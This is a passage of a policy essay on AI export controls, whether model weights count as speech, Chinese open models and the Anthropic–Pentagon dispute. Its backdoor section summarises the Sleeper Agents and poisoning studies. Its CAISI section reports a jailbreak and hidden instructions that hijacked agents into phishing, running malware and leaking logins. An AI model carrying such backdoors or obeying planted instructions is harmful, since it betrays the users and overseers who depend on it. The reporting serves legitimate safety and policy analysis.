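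Model weights fit export control law best because they are the technology itself. Fable 5's customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that the government might need some of those employees to fix the problem it was worried about.

Some outputs might also count as technology. If Fable 5 gave someone in Iran the information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool, sending that answer might be an export. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce never identified which controlled items the models would help anyone make. Most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking. To ban all its answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate out the dangerous ones, and the two sides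 disagreed about whether they could.

The Commerce Department took the broadest view and treated access to the model as a "release" of it. But its Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised companies that using software over the internet wasn't an export if the user received no technology or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access isn't enough. Someone who asks Fable 5 to repair a spreadsheet learns nothing about its weights.

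It is hard to see why a conversation with an AI model should count as a controlled release just because rivals can distil some of the model's abilities from its answers, though this is probably the government's best argument. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute most programs. Engineers can do this, laboriously, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code.

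The comparison isn't perfect, because AI companies seem to distil each other's models on a large scale. A court might take that seriously, but the distillation would be a better reason to limit accounts that send millions of questions than to cut off every foreigner.

The two legal provisions that Commerce cited don't fully match the order either. One lets the bureau stop exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Those services might well have wanted Mythos 5, but the order also covered civilians in allied countries such as Portugal.

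The other provision helps the government because it permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and expressly allows officials to impose them by informing a company. However, under the same section, agencies must identify those technologies together, in a process that includes public comment. Kessler's testimony that the letter had no interagency review is therefore another problem for the government, unless agencies had already identified such models as emerging technologies.

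Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the bureau lacked the power to control remote access, since the House would probably not have voted in January to grant a power the bureau already had. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm an existing power. The bureau's November rule on remote access to chips mostly avoids the question because it requires a licence for supplying the chips.

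One problem is that Congress designed export law for shipments. The lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, call it a poor fit for systems that produce unlimited new answers for possibly anonymous users. Nobody can inspect a model's future answers in advance the way a customs officer can check a crate's contents against a list.

A court nearly had to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, had been building Fable 5 into its products when its developers in Canada lost access. Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that no export classification covers models hosted in the cloud.

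Export controls are unusually hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted the bureau's decisions from the law people normally use to sue federal agencies. A company generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion had a decent argument that officials had gone beyond the statute, but it dropped the case in July, after access returned, and no judge ruled on the merits.

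Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who warned that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but she is right that the outcome does not prevent Commerce from sending another letter.

### The encryption cases

Requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a constitutional question that requiring one to sell chips doesn't, because the First Amendment protects speech and publishing is usually speech. American courts dealt with a similar question about encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption, even in some cases where the author only wanted to post it on a public website.

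Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department, which ran export controls at the time, told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States* (1999) a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that source code can be speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence almost as they pleased, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review.

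The ruling isn't binding, though people often cite it as if it had settled the matter. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a more secure precedent, though it binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the internet for his course. The Commerce Department told him he could freely send abroad a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence for the electronic version. A federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming.

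Under *Junger*, the government may still regulate what source code makes a computer do. To do so, it has to show that the harm is real, that the rule will reduce it, and that the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to a lower court because the rules had changed, without deciding whether the encryption controls met this test.

### Whether weights are speech

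The main argument against extending the encryption cases to model weights is that nobody reads weights for ideas. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Programmers also write source code themselves, while a training process produces weights.

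An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction survives only if it serves a compelling interest in the narrowest possible way. The article concedes that this is contestable. The argument also seems to go too far, since a machine that can hold a conversation is quite different from a recording of one.

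A better argument for protection is that researchers communicate by sharing weights. Publishing a model with its paper lets others check the result, and a law that bans the file also makes the paper less informative. This argument is stronger for a research model with full documentation than for a commercial release with no training data or code.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position on whether laws about AI models violate the First Amendment. It argues that if ChatGPT says Paul was the best Beatle, no human is telling another human so, and OpenAI's staff may all disagree. But it accepts that some laws about models could violate the amendment. A ban on models that criticise the president would be an obvious example, whether or not model weights are speech.

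If courts applied the *Junger* test to weights, evidence on marginal risk would help decide whether a restriction was lawful. Courts might well uphold a licence requirement for models that greatly help people attack hospitals, but a ban on all large open models would be much harder to defend. The government would struggle to show that either rule reduced harm if people could download an equally capable Chinese model.

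Something similar happened with nuclear secrets in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that year after another publication printed similar information.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any system that licenses them to include First Amendment protections. If a court later decides that weights are speech, a licensing system without these protections could collapse at once, possibly when officials most need it.

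The Supreme Court set out procedural protections against censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing. A censor must decide quickly and, to stop a film, must go to court and prove that it can be banned. The court must also rule promptly. If the same rules applied to model weights, officials might have 30 days to test a model and would then have to either allow its release or persuade a judge to stop it.

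This would be harder than judging a film, because the evidence might be classified and a judge would have to understand it within weeks. The developer would also have to wait for the decision, since nobody can undo publication. But the procedure would also address much of Anthropic's objection to the June letter, and that objection doesn't depend on whether weights are speech.

### Where controls can still work

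Khawam returned to the subject in September with *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), which argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one plausible chokepoint, because a developer needs thousands of them and they have to be shipped.

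If an American developer wants to run its best model in a data centre abroad, sending the unpublished weights there is clearly an export, and officials know who must apply for a licence. They could also make good security a condition of granting it. That condition would matter more than the application itself, because someone stealing the weights won't apply for a licence.

Licences work best when few people receive the weights. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten recipients, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. A single leak can put the model on the internet permanently, so licensing thousands of universities and companies would mostly delay the weights becoming public.

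A developer of open models could in theory check every downloader's identity and refuse people from certain countries. Just Security has argued that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about foreign risks. Identity checks would reduce foreign risk only until somebody shared a copy, but honest users would still have to prove who they were after that. They also would not address misuse by Americans at home.

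Hosted models are much easier to control in practice. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't work, says the firms that provide access are often in the best position to act. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours. If Congress gave the bureau clear authority over remote access, the restriction could also be much narrower, for example covering only customers in named countries or companies owned from those countries. Providers can check a company's ownership when it opens an account, which is far easier than checking the nationality of every user.

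Even an enforceable control can backfire if foreign customers find another supplier. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, writes that American restrictions on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. But weak controls eventually let American technology reach China and Russia. Reinsch sees no clear right answer, though he would put more effort into advancing American technology than into holding back rivals.

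A foreign customer who loses access to an American AI model may not need to wait for an alternative. A user in Toronto who lost access to Fable 5 in June could have downloaded GLM-5.2 as soon as its weights were public. American export law barely applies to such a model, because a Chinese developer publishes it in China and Americans import it. Only the Chinese government could have required a licence for its release, and it has since drafted its own controls.

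## Chinese open models and national dependence

Most arguments about open weights and national security are about which models a country should allow its developers to release. Because the strongest open-weight models now come from China, American officials also have to decide which foreign models American companies may use. Using a rival's models could be a security weakness. But if the United States bans them, those companies will pay more or use worse tools, and if it restricts American open models, more of the world will build on Chinese ones.

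### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. Moonshot said the model beat every competitor except Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手*, 2026). K3 also cost far less to use than comparable American models.

Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban leading Chinese models. Officials had been looking for ways to discourage their use since 2025. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Officials had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Decoder's *Trump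 administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models* reported that Commerce had drafted rules under its supply-chain powers, but that advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Some of those advisers had left by July 2026.

Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP" and threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied the charge, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates made it unlikely, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then for about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3, which left very little time to collect its answers and train on them. The dates don't rule out distillation from older Claude models.

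The reports of a ban prompted the open letter of 24 July, but the administration did not impose one. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the administration's framework for testing frontier models states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. In November, officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described this as a "name and shame" campaign and noted that officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

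The administration did act on computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the November rule on rented chips the administration's biggest technology control so far. Rhodium estimates that strictly enforcing the chip rules and ending H200 exports would raise America's lead in computing power over Chinese firms in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. That might delay Moonshot's next model, but it would not affect the models people already have.

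### Where the data goes

According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law obliges organisations to help the intelligence services, so people who type company secrets into the DeepSeek app are taking a risk. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025 because the company wouldn't properly explain what it did with personal data.

The app's privacy risk disappears when a company runs the weights on its own computers or rents the model from an American host. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. Politicians who cite the app's privacy policy as a reason to ban the weights are confusing two products.

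### Backdoors

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and in some cases taught the model to hide it better.

Testing is unlikely to find a backdoor by chance. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible triggers. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 300 million years. Investigators can do better by guessing likely triggers or looking for suspicious patterns in the model's internal calculations, but nobody can yet certify that a large model has no backdoor.

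A file of weights can't send messages by itself. The danger comes when a company uses the model to write its software or gives it tools and an internet connection, because a model with a hidden backdoor could then leak passwords when triggered. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted such a backdoor in a major open model.

The closest thing to evidence is a 2025 test by the security company CrowdStrike of the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote code with serious security holes 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line might have unintentionally made it perform worse on topics the government dislikes. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had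 done this on purpose, but a customer in Tibet would get worse code in either case.

American models aren't safe from backdoors either. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of size. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, but the result suggests that someone who posts text online might be able to tamper with an honest developer's model. Checking only Chinese models would miss such tampering in American ones.

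### Political censorship

Chinese rules require a developer to pass a government review of political content before offering a model to the public in China. The resulting behavior remains in the weights, so it persists wherever someone runs the model. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

Users can remove much of this censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering about 300 topics that China censors, and released the result as R1 1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Can Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 showed little censorship, but that compressing it to run on cheaper hardware brought back some refusals.

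How much the censorship matters depends on what the model is used for. A hotel guest asking a chatbot about a refund will never notice it, but a pupil asking an AI history tutor about the Tiananmen Square massacre might. A subtly slanted answer is worse than a refusal, because the pupil is less likely to notice it.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI published its fullest comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers, so the results apply to the downloadable models and not just to DeepSeek's app.

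CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The largest differences were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, the updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read while doing ordinary tasks. Agents based on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment.

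Eric Hartford, a developer who makes versions of open models with the refusals removed, accused CAISI's parent agency of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the evaluation hadn't found a backdoor or any hidden transfer of data. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave critics more to object to when he said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI will have trouble convincing foreigners that its tests are neutral when the secretary who oversees it has already chosen the conclusion, especially as some of the benchmarks were private and outsiders couldn't repeat them.

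The criticism doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the jailbreak and hijacking results support different conclusions. The jailbreak result is little help in judging the risk from a criminal who downloads the model, since a criminal can remove the safeguards of any open model, including an American one. The hijacking result should worry honest customers much more, because a company that lets a model read its email needs the model to resist a stranger's instructions, whatever country the model comes from.

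The cost result is the most fragile because it depends on which American model CAISI chose, how many tokens each model used and what providers charged that month. American companies have since moved a lot of work to Chinese models because they found them cheaper.

The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 weakened the case for a ban because K3 performed poorly at hacking compared with its peers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) summarised the result as "significantly below other frontier models". K3's weak safeguards endanger the owners of networks under attack, but an American company that uses K3 to answer customers' questions doesn't increase that danger.

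### Commercial dependence

The claim that Beijing wants to make American companies dependent on Chinese AI is the hardest of these to test. Some dependence does exist. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported that Anysphere, a San Francisco company, acknowledged that the latest version of its popular coding tool Cursor was based on a Moonshot model. Two Republican House committee chairmen have written to Anysphere and Airbnb as part of an investigation.

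Anysphere can keep the copy of the model it has downloaded, so it depends on Moonshot less than a buyer of gas or medicine depends on a foreign supplier, which has to keep delivering. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, Anysphere could switch to another open model, but it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, and its product might get worse in the meantime.

A slower danger is that cheap Chinese models drive other open developers out of the market. If American companies stopped training open models because nobody paid for them, a later Chinese decision to stop publishing would do much more harm. American companies haven't stopped yet, as Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December, but Ergo was much further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

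### What each response would prevent

The proposed responses deal with different dangers. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Response | Data sent to China | Backdoors and censorship | Criminal misuse | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Yes | Yes, in Chinese models | Hardly | Yes, at a high cost |
| Government procurement ban | In government | In government | No | Slightly |
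| Entity List | Little | Little | No | Partly, by scaring customers |
| Testing every model | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Support for American open models | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, but slowly |

A ban on using Chinese AI models would restrict companies such as Airbnb but would not stop ransomware gangs. Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. A ban would also have prevented Hugging Face from using a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models.

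A procurement ban is easier to defend because the government can choose its own suppliers, and a defence ministry has more reason than a hotel to worry about an undetectable trigger in a model. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would keep most federal agencies from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but private companies could still use it.

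The Entity List is poorly suited to this problem. American firms generally need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, but the concern about Kimi K3 is over what Americans receive from China. Just Security calls applying export controls to imports a "puzzling idea". A listing would still worry customers who wanted to avoid trouble with the Commerce Department. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but the administration held off on doing so, according to *Trump administration holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 Chinese companies*.

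Just Security proposes testing every sufficiently capable model for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. This would treat dangerous American and Chinese models alike. It wouldn't cover data protection or dependence, and a test for hidden triggers would catch only clumsy ones. Testing before release would also require Moonshot's cooperation, though China could hardly object in principle, since it already screens foreign models before allowing them onto its own market.

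Supporting American open models leaves companies free to choose. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to help Ai2 build fully open models. That is a large sum for academic research but might not pay for one leading model. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Warnings cost little, and they could help buyers provided the government also publishes the flaws it finds in American models.

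The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reports the alliance's argument that these models lower the cost of AI in many industries. The alliance's members benefit from cheap models, so its appeal is good evidence that businesses want them, but not that they are safe.

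### The charge of protectionism

The attempt to treat Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as acceptable is a "smokescreen for protectionism", according to Just Security. A ban would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which charge more than the Chinese developers. Guancha reports that a source close to the administration told Axios that a leading AI company or one of its allies proposes banning open models every three to five months. Chinese commentators also alleged protectionism. In Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, published by the state-run Global Times, experts said restrictions would expose weaknesses in the American AI industry.

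The charge fits some of the evidence, but OpenAI signed the letter against restrictions and Dario Amodei of Anthropic denied wanting a ban, which counts against the theory that their companies were behind the push for one. Some of the dangers also depend on where a model comes from. Chinese law imposes censorship and can compel a company to help spies, while American law doesn't do the same to Amazon, although American agencies have surveillance powers that worry foreigners.

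A model's origin matters much less for the risk of hacking. If an American developer published a model as capable as GLM-5.3, criminals could use it just as easily. An official who would ban the Chinese model over this risk but welcome an American equivalent is in effect protecting an industry. The distillation complaint is also commercial. Just Security argues that a company with such a complaint should take it to the International Trade Commission, where the company would have to produce evidence. The commission can block imports that infringe American intellectual property.

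### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Chinese developers have had good business reasons to release their models openly. Foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can run a downloaded model themselves. American chip controls leave Chinese companies short of computing power, but users abroad can run published models on hardware those companies don't have to supply. Alibaba can also rent out the servers that run Qwen. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented staff.

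These reasons could weaken as the models improve. A company with one of the world's best models can charge for access, and free copies compete with its own service. Moonshot withheld the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro for the first week or two after launch, when interest was highest.

The Chinese government also has doubts about foreign access to the most advanced models. In July, officials discussed possible restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

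### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The commerce ministry's reasons, which an American official might also have given, included the danger of AI that writes and modifies malware by itself.

The draft sets high limits for large models. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, citing an account linked to the state broadcaster, that it would cover any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, had more than 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but its 2.8 trillion weights put it well over the size limit. The draft would also restrict any model trained on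 what China classes as "important data" and ban the export of those trained on "core data", whatever their size.

China's draft export controls exclude technology that is already public, so people could keep sharing the Kimi and GLM weights now online. New open releases would count as exports but might qualify for automatic licences, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. American law is looser here, because publishing a model takes it outside the export rules.

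The draft also exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore sell foreigners access to a powerful model on its own servers without a licence, but might need one to give them the weights. If Beijing used these powers strictly, foreign customers would have to send their data to China to use the best Chinese models, a danger they can avoid with open weights.

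Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have published a final version by early December. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed registration within a week, and MiniMax's registration covers some models it hasn't released yet, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, 2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November. So far the rules haven't noticeably slowed anyone. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets them as a signal from Beijing that it could stop the flow of open models if it wanted to.

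### Countries that depend on both

The United States and China have both moved to restrict other countries' access to their AI models. The American order against Fable 5 in June cut off every foreign customer, and China proposed its controls four months later. After the June order, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

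Governments want what they call "AI sovereignty". *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes this as the ability to make choices in the national interest, since few countries think they can build everything themselves. Many will try to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with local ones, which may be modified versions of foreign open models. The programme found that these governments worry more about dependence than about catastrophic misuse. An American diplomat who asks them to give up Chinese open models for safety reasons will therefore need to offer something in return, such as access to American models that a future president can't easily withdraw.

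Some governments might build a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that neither superpower controls. They would have to agree on standards and buy together, and the Stanford programme expects Washington to try to make separate deals with them instead. Countries that use open models also still need chips. A health ministry that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November can keep using it however the Chinese rules turn out, but it probably runs the model on American hardware and will need to replace the model once it falls too far behind newer ones.

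## What if the government abuses its oversight?

To oversee AI, a government needs information about the strongest models, early access to them, and power over the companies that make them. Officials could use these to spy on opponents, favour friendly companies or stay in office illegally. A safety policy could then help create the lasting tyranny that Caplan feared might be worse than extinction.

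The argument is stronger against some policies than others. A chip that reports which country it is in gives officials almost no information they could use against a citizen. The preview in Executive Order 14409 creates far more opportunity for abuse because it can give the government early access to a model that excels at hacking. The NSA, which has a central role in the preview, also breaks into foreign computers. Since the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agency is allowed to reserve for its own use any security holes a model finds.

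A government can also misuse AI without overseeing it, by buying a commercial model or downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. As with open weights, it is fair to judge oversight by how much danger it adds. Oversight mainly gives the government a head start and a way to punish companies that refuse to cooperate.

In August 2026, a federal judge found that the US government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. An appeals court rejected a similar claim a month later. The government had used purchasing law, so officials evidently don't need AI safety rules to pressure an AI company.

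### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a person's decision. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

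In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

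The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier shouldn't add its own limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The argument has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Still, sellers often refuse terms they dislike, and the buyer can normally go elsewhere.

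Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the contractor was Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

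On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military could not do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

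The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

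### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two similar laws, and Congress assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. So Anthropic sued in both Washington and California on 9 March.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
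| Whose tampering counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect, and that no statute let Hegseth bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. In a four-page memo, Michael had attributed this distrust partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The law also requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures, and she found no sign that it had.

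The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) puts more weight on Anthropic's control over how Claude behaves. The two-judge majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The majority also held that Anthropic didn't need a bad motive to count as a risk, because the law looks at a company's conduct and not at its reasons.

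Anthropic said it could not access a deployed model and switch it off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. Both statements are true, but the Pentagon already tests each version and decides when to install it. This should catch many unwanted changes, though perhaps not a well-hidden one.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that the opacity that worried the judges isn't unique to Claude. If shaping a model's behaviour makes its developer a risk, the law could cover every AI company. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought Congress meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

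The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two decisions are compatible on that point. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin thought the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the appeals court thought the government excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Hegseth's post supports Lin's view, because in it he attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology at length. The timing supports the appeals court's view, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years before the refusal without losing its contracts.

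### Where the dispute stands

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A month later the case was still open. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

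The Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, according to MeriTalk. But April press reports cited by the California court said that the NSA and NASA had begun using the company's Mythos model. It is hard to see why the government would use a model from a company it thought might sabotage its systems.

Even a temporary designation can do a lot of damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the September decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would make future abuses harder for the public to find out about.

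### What the law allows the government to search

The surveillance ban mattered because American law lets the government get some personal information without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant for a search. But in the 1970s, the Supreme Court ruled that people lose this protection for some information they give to a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for phone location history, ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of it from the phone company.

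Some agencies buy data instead of getting a warrant for it. Apps and advertisers collect people's locations, and brokers sell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data and didn't think *Carpenter* required it to get a warrant. It said its staff had searched the American part of the data five times in two and a half years, each time with special permission. The NSA acknowledged in a letter published in January 2024 that it buys some records of Americans' internet traffic.

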